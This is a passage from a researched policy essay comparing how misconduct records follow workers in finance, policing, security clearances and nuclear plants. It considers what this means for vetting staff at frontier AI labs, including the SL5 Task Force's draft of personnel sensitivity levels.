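Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the BrokerCheck records of about 1.2 million advisers for 2005 to 2015. They counted six of BrokerCheck's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including departures after allegations and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that were still pending or had failed.

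About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record. Among advisers with a new misconduct disclosure, 48% left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% rate for leavers without recent misconduct. Only about a quarter of advisers with a new disclosure had left the industry a year later.

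People who leave a firm by choice may differ from those it pushes out, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Egan and colleagues also looked at firms that closed, where everybody needed a new job. Advisers at these firms with misconduct in the previous year were 16 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to find a new job in the industry. So new employers penalised misconduct, though many still hired people with a record of it.

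Financial advisers with a misconduct record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to have new misconduct in a given year. This holds among advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, so it doesn't merely reflect differences between firms. Of the currently registered advisers with any misconduct, 38% had at least two disclosures, compared with the roughly 6.6% expected if misconduct were distributed randomly among advisers. The published version, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019), likewise classes about a third of advisers with misconduct as repeat offenders.

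The risk of another disclosure falls with time. An adviser had about an 11% chance in the year after the first disclosure, 4% five years later and 1.5% nine years later, compared with 0.6% for the average adviser. The first-year figure may be partly inflated by single episodes that led to both a dismissal and a settlement. Such double counting is less likely after nine years, when the risk was still more than twice the average. The decline gives some support to time limits like Britain's six years, at least for lesser breaches.

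The firms that hired these advisers were smaller than the firms that hired other leavers, paid almost $15,000 a year less, and employed more people with misconduct records. Firms that hired more advisers with such records were also less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. Egan and colleagues suggest that these firms survive because many of their customers don't know that the records exist or how to read them.

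The fivefold figure covers all advisers with a record, including those who stayed at the same firm, so it doesn't directly measure what happens after a move. It also depends partly on how many complaints an adviser's customers make. Someone who sells risky products to hundreds of retired people will probably attract more complaints, year after year, than an equally honest colleague with a dozen wealthy clients. Egan and colleagues controlled for advisers' experience and qualifications, but these only roughly indicate who their clients are.

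### Police officers hired after being fired

Grunwald and Rappaport measured the effect of a move more directly, using Florida's employment records for 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 agencies between 1988 and 2016. They counted resignations as firings when the state had recorded that the officer resigned while under investigation or to avoid dismissal. In an average year, just under 1,100 officers, or about 3% of those employed that year, were working for a new agency after being fired from another. Almost 800 of them had been fired for misconduct.

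Only 17% of officers fired from their last job found another police job, compared with 39% of officers who had never been fired and left for any reason, including retirement. The median wait for those who did return was 350 days, compared with 17 days for the never-fired group. Fired officers who returned moved 44 miles on average, about the same as the 42 miles for officers who had never been fired, despite a common belief that fired officers go unusually far.

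Police officers fired from their last job tended to move to smaller and poorer agencies. On average, they went from an agency with 343 officers to one with 194, and the new agency's budget was about half as large. The areas they moved to had slightly larger Black populations, but no more crime.

Agencies that hired previously fired police officers eventually fired 18.4% of them, compared with 8.7% of experienced officers with no previous firing and 10.5% of recruits in their first police job. The state also received nearly twice as many complaints about the previously fired officers' moral character. To compare these officers with people an agency might have hired instead, Grunwald and Rappaport matched each one with never-fired officers who had joined other agencies within 50 miles and 90 days. The gap remained, with 18.6% of the previously fired officers losing their new jobs this way,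 compared with 10.8% of the matched officers.

Grunwald and Rappaport think the most likely explanation is that rehired officers behave worse on average. Closer monitoring by agencies that know these officers are risky doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. The state opens about a third of the complaints itself, for example after an arrest or a news report, and rehired officers received about twice as many of those too. They also continued to lose their jobs more often in their fourth to seventh years, when extra scrutiny would probably have eased. Comparing officers within the same agency hardly changed the results, so bad employers don't explain much of the gap either.

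That average covers a lot of variation. The study can't distinguish an officer fired for brutality from one fired for lying on a timesheet, and it found very little that predicted which rehired officers would lose their next job. If Florida's agencies had turned away 100 recently fired officers and hired the matched ones instead, they would have had about 8 fewer firings, but 81 people who were never fired again would have lost their chance of a job. That might be a good trade for people who carry guns and can arrest others, but it isn't obviously a good one for every job at an AI lab.

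Florida required agencies to look into an applicant's employment history, so ignorance can't explain all of these hires. Some chiefs had few other applicants, and others thought an officer had been treated unfairly or deserved a second chance. In Texas, a regional drug task force hired Tom Coleman even though its background check had found accusations and disciplinary problems. His uncorroborated testimony led to drug charges against about 50 people in the small town of Tulia, roughly 40 of them Black, and most were convicted. The governor pardoned them in 2003.

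### What happens when a record disappears

Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, studied brokers who asked arbitrators to erase entries from their misconduct records. They found 6,660 requests filed between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms made in that period. The rules on customer complaints allow erasure only if the claim was false, impossible or clearly mistaken, or if the broker was not involved. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

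Brokers who had won an erasure were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to have new misconduct. The deleted entries therefore contained useful information about future risk, even though arbitrators had found reasons to remove them. The erasure itself may not have changed anyone's behaviour, because brokers who ask for one have usually worked longer, deal more with the public and already have more complaints against them.

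To separate the two, Honigsberg and Jacob used the chance involved in selecting arbitrators. FINRA's software drew up a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and the two sides struck out names and ranked the rest. By chance, some lists contained more lenient arbitrators than others, so two brokers with equally strong cases could have quite different chances of success for reasons unrelated to their honesty. If brokers with lenient lists later had more misconduct, the erasure itself was probably the cause.

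The results suggest that erasure leads to more allegations, but they are not conclusive. When each list is judged by its median arbitrator, erasure led to 0.31 more years with a new allegation, counting allegations that were later erased. With the mean, the effect was only 0.04 years, which is indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is clearer that brokers who won one erasure went on to win more, with 0.16 to 0.20 more years containing a successful erasure. This was partly because they made more requests and partly because they succeeded more often.

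FINRA has since made complaints harder to erase. Since October 2023, arbitrators have had to agree unanimously to remove a customer's complaint, and brokers who bring a separate case to have one removed no longer help choose the panel. The 84% figure is therefore a poor guide to how requests fare today.

### Prediction is not deterrence

A misconduct record might help a later employer predict how someone will behave. It might also deter misconduct, because people know the record will follow them. These studies provide good evidence that records predict behavior, but much less evidence that they deter misconduct.

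Both the adviser study and the Florida study show that people with a record are riskier on average than their colleagues. Neither compares a profession with records to the same profession without them, so they don't show whether records deter misconduct. For example, 7% of advisers committed misconduct with BrokerCheck in place, but the figure might have been 10% without it.

The study of erased records comes closer, because chance partly determined who kept a record. Keeping one may have made brokers more careful, since FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely and an erased offence no longer counts. But it may also have pushed them out of the industry, leaving them no clients to cheat. Honigsberg and Jacob found some evidence that erasure helped brokers keep their jobs, though they doubt this was the main reason for the new allegations. Their results apply only to borderline cases,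 in which a strict panel would have refused erasure and a lenient one would have granted it, so they don't show how a broker with a flagrant offence would have responded.

Selection can bias predictions in both directions. Employers presumably avoid the worst candidates, so the fired officers who find new jobs are probably better than those who don't. If agencies had to take everyone, the share fired again might be well above 18.4%. But employers with low standards may hire more people with records and supervise them badly, which would make those workers look worse than they are. Egan and colleagues found strong signs of this sorting among financial firms. In Florida, differences between agencies seemed to matter little.

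### Under-reporting, quiet exits and hostile reports

Employers often don't report misconduct. In 2016 Illinois passed a law that required police agencies to notify the state when an officer left over serious misconduct. Two years later agencies had submitted only 26 names, and 10 of those officers had found other police work, according to reporting that Grunwald and Rappaport cite. Hospitals can avoid reporting a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank by making a suspension 30 days instead of 31.

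States also seldom revoke police certificates, so even a complete index would omit most fired officers. None of the rehired officers in the Florida study was known to have lost their certificate there before starting the new job. Louisiana, Mississippi and Wyoming revoked no certificates in 2015. When Grunwald and Rappaport wrote in 2020, five states had no power to revoke certificates and another twenty required a criminal conviction first. Several, including California and Massachusetts, have since passed stronger laws.

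Quiet resignations remain a problem where the rules don't cover them. An Ohio police department let Tim Loehmann resign after what his supervisors called a "dangerous loss of composure" during firearms training. Cleveland's police then hired him without reading his personnel file, and in 2014 he shot and killed twelve-year-old Tamir Rice. Loehmann had kept his certificate, so the index would not have helped, but a phone call or a look at his file would have.

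Workers can also escape a register by taking related jobs that it doesn't cover. Honigsberg and Jacob traced a random sample of brokers who had sought an erasure and changed jobs. After failing to get one, about half took registered roles at other brokerages. Others took unregistered jobs at brokerages or joined financial firms that FINRA doesn't regulate. One man who had made 39 erasure requests worked as an investment adviser until the federal securities regulator barred him.

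Compulsory reports can also be unfair to the worker. When a broker leaves, clients may follow, so the old firm has a motive to describe the departure harshly. Honigsberg and Jacob cite a 2018 Bloomberg article on banks that "smear their exiting brokers". A customer's complaint can appear on BrokerCheck before anyone has checked it, even if it names the wrong broker. The reports still predict misconduct on average, but individual entries can be false.

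It is hard to know how many entries are false. Arbitrators' willingness to erase them may be weak evidence that they were false, because arbitrators may often have heard only the broker's side. A customer who has accepted a settlement has little reason to come back and argue. Welsch (2021), in *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records*, reports a count by an association of investors' lawyers, in which erasures rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018. The association must have counted a narrower set of cases at the start, because Honigsberg and Jacob found nearly 4,600 successful erasures over ten years.

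Contesting a report costs money and must be done within a time limit. Honigsberg and Jacob telephoned 554 brokers to ask why more of them didn't try. Only 19 agreed to talk, and several of those hadn't known the process existed. Most who knew the cost put it at $25,000 to $50,000. In *Expungement Order Denied* (2026), a case published by California's financial regulator, the DFPI, a broker with 22 years' experience asked to have a $5,000 complaint removed after more than fifteen years. The customer had settled within two months and remained his client. The request failed, and the findings cite a rule that bars claims after six years.

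### A licence, a regulator and a duty to report

Like these professions, the frontier AI industry has few employers, and its staff can do serious harm. But it lacks the legal arrangements that make misconduct records effective.

Most of these fields require a licence, certificate or registration. A New Jersey nurse without a licence or a Florida officer who loses their certificate can't work for any employer in the state. A record that can't bar someone from working only informs the next employer, which may hire the person anyway, as many brokerages and police agencies do. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model or handle its weights. A licence for each worker isn't essential, however. In British finance, most of the staff covered by regulatory references have no personal licence, but their employers need a regulator's permission to operate and can lose it.

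A regulator decides what employers must report, can penalise those that fail to, and gives workers somewhere to complain other than the firm that accused them. No public body does this for AI lab staff, and neither California's law nor the EU's code requires a lab to report why an individual left.

The legal duty to report takes the decision away from an employer that would gain nothing by reporting voluntarily. It also makes a report less of an accusation, since the firm must file one for everyone who leaves. The police index has existed for over two decades and police agencies across the country can search it, but it is weaker because states can choose not to contribute records. A voluntary register of AI researchers would have the same weakness, and because researchers are not licensed, it would also have no formal revocations to record.

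## Security clearances and the private version proposed for AI labs

The US security clearance system has something like a licence, an authority that oversees it, and a duty to report, all of which AI labs lack. A clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The government keeps the decision and the file behind it, so both outlast any one job. Frontier labs can't grant clearances or read these files, but a task force has drafted a private version of the system for them, with help from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

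### From sponsorship to a decision

A government agency or a contractor with classified work must sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance, usually after a conditional job offer, and the job must require access to classified information. The applicant then goes through a questionnaire, an initial screening, an investigation and a decision, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 guide from RAND. The two main levels are Secret, for information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, for information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage".

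The questionnaire, Standard Form 86 or SF-86, runs to more than 100 pages and covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. According to *What's the Secret to Filling Out the Employment Section of the SF-86* (2019), from ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers, applicants must disclose for each job whether, in the past seven years, the employer fired them, they quit after hearing they would be fired, or they left by mutual agreement after allegations of misconduct. They must therefore report such a resignation even if an ordinary reference would not mention it. Deliberately lying on the form is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison.

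Investigators check the answers against records and may interview the applicant, former supervisors and other people who know them. The applicant signs a release that lets former employers share information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more than 95% of these investigations.

Suppose the engineer who copied training code to a personal drive, and whose old lab never sued, applied for a job that needed a clearance. The engineer would have to disclose the dismissal on the SF-86, because hiding it would be a crime, and an investigator could take the signed release to the old lab. The lab could still confirm no more than the dates of employment, because only companies with classified work must open personnel files to investigators. But lying would be much riskier for the engineer than on an ordinary job application.

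Trained government adjudicators make clearance decisions using Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has applied across the government since June 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

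The engineer's copying could raise concerns under three of the guidelines, judging by the examples in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. Breaking a written agreement with an employer falls under personal conduct. Storing protected information on an unauthorised system falls under handling of protected information, a guideline that also covers companies' proprietary information. Downloading it to an unauthorised device falls under use of information technology.

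None of this disqualifies anyone automatically. Adjudicators apply SEAD 4's whole-person concept, weighing good and bad information together. They consider nine factors, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, the person's motive and age at the time, and how likely it is to recur. If doubt remains, they must decide in favour of national security. Someone who sent a restricted document to the wrong address five years ago and reported it at once would probably pass, but the engineer who copied code on purpose probably wouldn't if assessed a month later.

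The whole-person test leaves a lot to judgement. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another refuses.

### Reporting, suspension and appeal

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. It has moved them to continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks seven kinds of information, including criminal, credit and foreign travel records. Clearance holders also complete an updated questionnaire every five years. The software can detect an arrest or an unpaid debt soon after it happens, but it can't detect a conversation about a classified project.

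Clearance holders have to report on themselves and each other. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process, set out these duties in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (SEAD 3) in 2017. According to the National Law Review, contractors' staff must report foreign passports, attempts to blackmail or entice them, media requests for classified information, and contact with foreign nationals that involves "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact".

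Clearance holders must also report colleagues who ignore security rules, misuse drugs or have wealth they can't explain. ClearanceJobs' *Watercooler Gossip or National Security Risk* (2024) notes that many are uncomfortable reporting colleagues, and that some still don't fully understand their duty to report themselves.

If a report or an alert raises a serious concern, the government can suspend the clearance while it investigates. The holder gets formal notice, according to ClearanceJobs, so there is little doubt about when a suspension has begun. The holder can't do classified work during the suspension, even though nobody has yet decided that they did anything wrong, and a contractor with no other work for them may let them go.

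Before the Defense Department denies or revokes a contractor employee's clearance, it must send them a Statement of Reasons. They have 20 days to answer it and 15 days to appeal an adverse decision, according to *The Whole-Person Concept*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers. They can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can bring a lawyer and question witnesses.

These hearings often concern conduct at an earlier employer. In one case, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) considered allegations that a linguist had misbehaved while working for a contractor between 2015 and 2019 and had falsified two clearance applications. In another, the concerns included job terminations, broken rules and arrests. DOHA publishes its decisions without the applicants' names, so anyone can see how it weighs such evidence. No AI lab publishes anything similar about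 its internal investigations.

Courts rarely reconsider the merits of a clearance decision. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy had refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, partly because of criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board hearing federal workers' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the refusal. The board could check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had followed proper procedure, and whether it could have moved Egan to other work.

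The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction of how someone will behave, that the executive branch is best placed to make such predictions, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. Lower courts have since refused to hear many discrimination claims that would require them to second-guess a clearance decision. Workers can therefore contest the facts within the government, but they can rarely get a judge to rule that it misjudged them.

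### What follows a worker to the next employer

A clearance can follow a worker from one agency to another because agencies honour each other's decisions, a practice called reciprocity. A 2018 directive, SEAD 7, requires an agency to accept another's clearance at the same or a higher level, normally within five working days. An agency can refuse if, for example, the clearance is suspended or temporary, or if new adverse information has come to light. Shared criteria make reciprocity easier. When the Department of Energy adopted the 13 guidelines, it said in the Federal Register (2017) that it had no choice.

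The Department of War, formerly called the Defense Department, takes up to two days on average to accept a worker who already has a clearance, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting. That is almost fast enough for AI researchers who change labs over a weekend. It is less clear how well this practice of accepting existing clearances, called reciprocity, works elsewhere in the government. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, notes that in 2024 ODNI had no reliable data on the extent to which agencies were granting it.

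Reports of security violations also follow workers between employers. When a contractor reports a violation, the government attaches an incident report to the worker's record. If the worker moves to another contractor, the new company's security officer can usually see that an incident is open, though not always the details. Because the old employer has already reported the violation to the government, it doesn't have to decide whether to warn a competitor.

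If the person resigns before the government reaches a decision, the government generally stops work on the case because nobody is sponsoring the clearance any more. Officials call this "loss of jurisdiction". ClearanceJobs explains that it is neither a denial nor a revocation. The person can truthfully say that they have never lost a clearance.

If a cleared worker leaves a job with a security incident unresolved, the incident stays on file, and someone has to deal with it if the worker later seeks another cleared job. But if the new job doesn't need a clearance, the employer has no access to the file. A systems administrator under investigation for copying classified documents could resign from a defence contractor and join a frontier lab, and the lab's background check might find only the job title and dates.

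The gap can also hurt innocent people, because someone wrongly accused can't clear their name until a new employer agrees to sponsor them and wait. At a 2026 meeting with officials, contractors complained that an open continuous vetting alert can halt an employee's move to a new project and that the government sets no clear deadline for resolving one, ClearanceJobs reported.

### Aaron Alexis and Jack Teixeira

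On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He was a computer technician for a Navy subcontractor called The Experts, and had a Secret clearance from his time in the Navy Reserve. The background report for that clearance mentioned a 2004 arrest for deflating the tyres of a man's car, but not that he had used a gun to do it. When The Experts hired him in 2012, reciprocity meant it could rely on the clearance the Navy had granted four years earlier, even though the report behind that decision was incomplete.

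In August 2013, while working in Rhode Island, Alexis told local police that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. His employer briefly withdrew his access. His mother told the company that he had been paranoid before. The Navy's investigation found that managers decided not to tell the government because they considered the information rumour and worried about invading his privacy. The investigation concluded that he would have lost his access if they had reported him. The local police had also alerted police at the Navy base, who took no effective action.

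Contractors don't have to report rumours, but a mother's first-hand account of her son's illness is more than a rumour. The company had a clear legal duty to report it, and a government office to report it to, but did not. Its managers seem to have hesitated for much the same reasons that ordinary employers are cautious about references. The shooting helped persuade the government to adopt continuous vetting. Automated checks might have caught Alexis's arrests, including one in 2010 for firing a gun in his flat, but probably not what he told his managers.

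Jack Teixeira, an IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance when he posted hundreds of pages of classified material to a Discord chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty to six charges, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Jack Teixeira's superiors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. They wrote memos about further incidents in October and the following January. An Air Force investigation found that some members of his unit deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they expected the officials to overreact. It concluded that the leaks would probably have ended months earlier if those members had come forward. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

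Warnings about Teixeira didn't get from one office to another on the same base, so the failure occurred within a single employer. According to prosecutors, after police had denied him a gun permit over remarks he made at school, he applied again and cited his position of trust in the government. People can treat a clearance as proof of good character long after the facts it was based on have changed.

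These are two notorious failures among millions of clearance holders, so they are weak evidence of how many breaches the system prevents. But they show that legal powers, criminal penalties and a central file don't help much when a manager decides not to record something or pass it on. A private system would also depend on managers to record and share what they know, and it would have less legal backing.

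### How many people, and how long it takes

The Department of War alone had about 5.5 million people eligible for classified access in early fiscal year 2026, according to ClearanceJobs, but only 2.2 to 2.4 million of them were in jobs that used it. Most of the other 3 million or more had left cleared roles but kept their eligibility, which makes them attractive to contractors who can't wait for a new clearance. The count excludes four intelligence agencies.

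The wait is long. For contractors' employees, an initial Top Secret clearance now takes 243 days on average, and a Secret clearance takes 197.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Luke Metz's last stay at OpenAI lasted less than eight months. A lab that made every new researcher wait that long before working with a model would struggle to recruit. However, the Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through federal vetting of all kinds can start work on a preliminary decision, though that share is uncertain because only about half of agencies supplied data.

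Published clearance times depend on what officials count. The council's figure for a Top Secret investigation is only 60 days, but it covers the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out adjudication. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, found that the council first reported a government-wide figure of 104 days for a Secret clearance in one quarter, then later changed the figure to 92 without explanation. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness figures it checked were inaccurate, and that much of what the government reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

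Continuous vetting has added to the workload. DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Of these, cases arising from alerts tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. An AI lab would have far fewer people to check, but it would also have to either hire enough investigators to resolve alerts or leave staff under suspicion for months.

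### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. In March it published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft would give every position at a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though the draft says that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

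Employees at every level would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The lab would check it against sources a private company can lawfully use. Higher levels would involve more checks, monitoring and duties.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private SF-86, periodic criminal checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1 | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
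| SenL-3 | More monitoring | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and with references | Notify the lab of travel; accept that critical operations need two people |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, the most intensive monitoring, rescreening every 13 months | Follow special rules for custodians; accept restrictions after leaving |

The draft leaves the details to a separate framework document, including the adjudication criteria and the restrictions on workers after they leave. These restrictions come closest to holding workers accountable across employers, but they seem meant to protect the old lab's secrets rather than to warn the new lab about a breach.

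Rescreening would be much more frequent than the government's old reinvestigations. But many researchers leave within two years, so someone at SenL-1 might be rescreened only once. The interviews could add more, because a reference who would put nothing in writing might tell a skilled interviewer why a candidate left their last job.

Thiergart and colleagues call the framework the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they also call private vetting "inherently limited". Their first open question is whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5, or whether labs will need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be a later wording of the framework, presents a formal government partnership and the five levels as separate paths and describes the partnership as stronger.

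The draft therefore adds other safeguards to vetting. Critical operations on protected models would need two people, and at least one would have to be a SenL-5 custodian when the weights are involved. Only people at SenL-5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. Thiergart and colleagues say two-person approval is more important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries.

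The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Top Secret clearances currently take about eight months, so a lab that relied on them would have to start the process before it knew it needed them. Private vetting would probably be faster, which is one good argument for it.

### What a private copy lacks

A lab can't search the federal law enforcement databases, old clearance files and incident reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) uses. So it would not learn that a systems administrator had resigned from a defence contractor during an investigation unless the administrator disclosed it.

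A lab also lacks the government's legal authority. Someone could lose their job for lying on a Private SF-86, but the lie wouldn't be a federal crime, as it is on the government's form. The lab couldn't copy every question from that form either, because American disability law generally forbids employers to ask about mental health before making a job offer, and California restricts questions about arrests that didn't lead to conviction. The draft's list of unsolved problems includes monitoring in California and Illinois, and screening people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

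The biggest gap for accountability across employers is that the draft's personnel rules include no equivalent of reciprocity, under which one lab would accept another's decision, and no shared file of incidents. A SenL-5 custodian who lost access for bypassing the two-person rule could start again at a second lab, even one that used the same five levels. A researcher with an excellent record at one lab would also have to repeat the whole process at the next.

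The draft's personnel rules don't set out an appeal to anyone outside the lab. A contractor's employee gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing, whereas a lab could demote someone to SenL-2 based on a colleague's account without ever showing them that account. For a specialist in training large models, losing access to the weights may amount to losing the job.

Lab employees might be better off in one respect. *Egan* protects the government's judgement about who can be trusted with its secrets, but doesn't give private companies the same protection for their own vetting decisions. An employee who thought a low level reflected their nationality or a complaint about safety could ask an ordinary court to examine the lab's reasons.

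### Help from the government under NSPM-11

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and testing companies' defences.

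The agencies have to develop partnerships, but the partnerships don't have to include vetting. Participation is voluntary for labs, as the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* points out. The clause doesn't specify whether an agency would search its own files on a candidate, train a lab's investigators or give advice. It also doesn't give labs a right to see government records, and the memorandum is subject to existing law, including privacy limits on what agencies can disclose.

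The memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October. It is not clear whether any agency has since helped a lab vet its staff. The clause doesn't require agencies to announce partnerships or report on them publicly, so a lab could already be receiving help without its employees knowing.

A candidate whom a lab rejected on an agency's advice would have few of the protections that normally come with a government judgement. Because they would not be applying for a clearance, they would not be entitled to a Statement of Reasons or a DOHA hearing. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

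Government help would be most useful against foreign intelligence services, because agencies may know things about a candidate's contacts that no private investigator could find. It would help less with ordinary breaches at other labs, because an agency can only search what someone has reported to it, and a lab that dismisses an engineer for copying training code has no general duty to tell the government.

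## Reliability programmes for nuclear and biological work

American nuclear power plants share a record of people who have lost access, which one operator can consult before admitting someone from another. The SL5 Task Force's draft includes no such record. Most of the plants belong to private companies, and the work doesn't normally require a security clearance. At laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, the FBI checks everyone who wants access. Both the plants and the laboratories are closer to frontier AI labs than defence contractors are, because they mainly guard dangerous equipment and materials, not classified documents.

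### How a nuclear plant decides whom to trust

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors but leaves vetting to the companies that run them. The federal rule *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) requires each company to have "high assurance" that people with unescorted access are trustworthy and reliable. The rule also covers people who never enter the plant but could affect its safety or security electronically, such as a network administrator working from home.

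After the applicant consents, the company checks their identity, credit history, character references and criminal record. It also questions their employers from the past three years, including every employer in the most recent year, however short the job. The applicant must give the reason for any dismissal and say whether the employer would hire them again.

Ordinary employers can still refuse to answer. If one hasn't replied within three business days, the plant notes the refusal and confirms the job through another source. A software company that dismissed someone for theft can therefore withhold that from the plant, as it could from any other recruiter. But once the applicant has signed a release, another nuclear plant must supply what the new plant asks for about any denial or "unfavorable termination" of access.

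Every new applicant takes a standardised psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist decides in advance which scores require an interview. People in critical jobs, including reactor operators, armed guards and plant network administrators, are interviewed whatever their score.

After that, the plant relies heavily on colleagues. Everyone with access learns to recognise worrying behaviour, passes an exam on it and must report concerns. An official at the plant then reassesses the person reported, and must suspend or end their access during the inquiry if there is reason to doubt them. Workers must also promptly report their own arrests. As in the clearance system, colleagues who like someone or fear an overreaction may say nothing.

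### The record that follows a worker between plants

Federal law requires plant operators to share vetting results, which they do through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, organised its vetting guideline to make sharing easier. NEI (2014) notes that operators commit to the guideline through the PADS participation agreement, so they follow common procedures under a contract between companies.

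An applicant may withdraw consent to a check, but the operator must still finish the enquiries already under way, record the reason the applicant gave and share the information with other operators. In the clearance system, by contrast, the government usually makes no decision about a worker who resigns during an investigation. If a plant learns something damaging about someone who now has access at another plant, it must tell that plant the same day.

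The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization* says workers denied access at one nuclear plant can still apply to others, although each of those plants can see the denial. A new plant can't let the person in, even with an escort, until it has completed a full initial vetting and reached its own decision.

Workers who left a nuclear plant on good terms can move to another quickly. If they apply within 30 days, they need only give consent, disclose their history and prove their identity. If the gap is between 30 days and a year, the new plant can restore their access first and finish the employment enquiries within the next five business days. A similar rule would hardly delay most AI researchers.

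If AI labs had followed the same rule when the engineer copied training code to a personal drive, the first lab would have recorded the dismissal as an unfavourable termination of access, even though it never called the police. The second lab would have seen the entry and could have asked for details before deciding whether to hire the engineer. If the engineer had failed to mention the termination, the second lab could have refused access for that reason alone.

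### What a nuclear worker can contest

Someone who loses access has the right to hear the grounds, add information and get an "impartial and independent internal management review". If the worker asks in writing, the operator must also supply the information behind its decision, though it can conceal who provided it. But the reviewer works for the same company, and the worker has no access in the meantime. The NRC does not routinely review denials or check whether the accusations behind them are true, though it will hear a complaint that a plant had no proper appeal process.

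The rule also distinguishes an unfinished check from an adverse finding. An operator that withdraws access because a background check is late reports the withdrawal to other operators as "administrative" and may not call it a denial. If the worker then passes the check, the operator must immediately remove any link to the withdrawal from the worker's records. AI labs could make the same distinction when an engineer's downloads have set off an alarm that nobody has investigated yet.

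A denial stays on file for five years, even if the plant later restores the person's access. Plants can set stricter standards than the NRC requires. A worker who broke one plant's unusually strict rule may therefore have to explain the denial at plants that would have tolerated the same conduct.

The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June, would relax the system. It would cut the five-year record to three years and end repeat credit checks, which the NRC thinks add little to updated criminal records and colleagues' reports. Supervisors who see a worker often would no longer have to write an annual review. Operators that could show attackers had no achievable targets at their reactor could also skip psychological assessments. The NRC extended the public comment period in July (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026).

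The NRC also plans to inspect less. In April its commissioners approved retiring the separate inspection procedure for access authorisation and moving the most important parts of the old procedures into two broader ones. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that routine security inspection would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

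AI labs designing their own checks should take the NRC's view of credit checks seriously, because it draws on years of experience. But a presidential order had told the agency to reduce burdens on the industry, so its choices don't rest on effectiveness alone. The shorter record would matter most for holding workers accountable across employers. Five years after a first disclosure, financial advisers still had several times the average risk of new misconduct, although nuclear workers may well be different.

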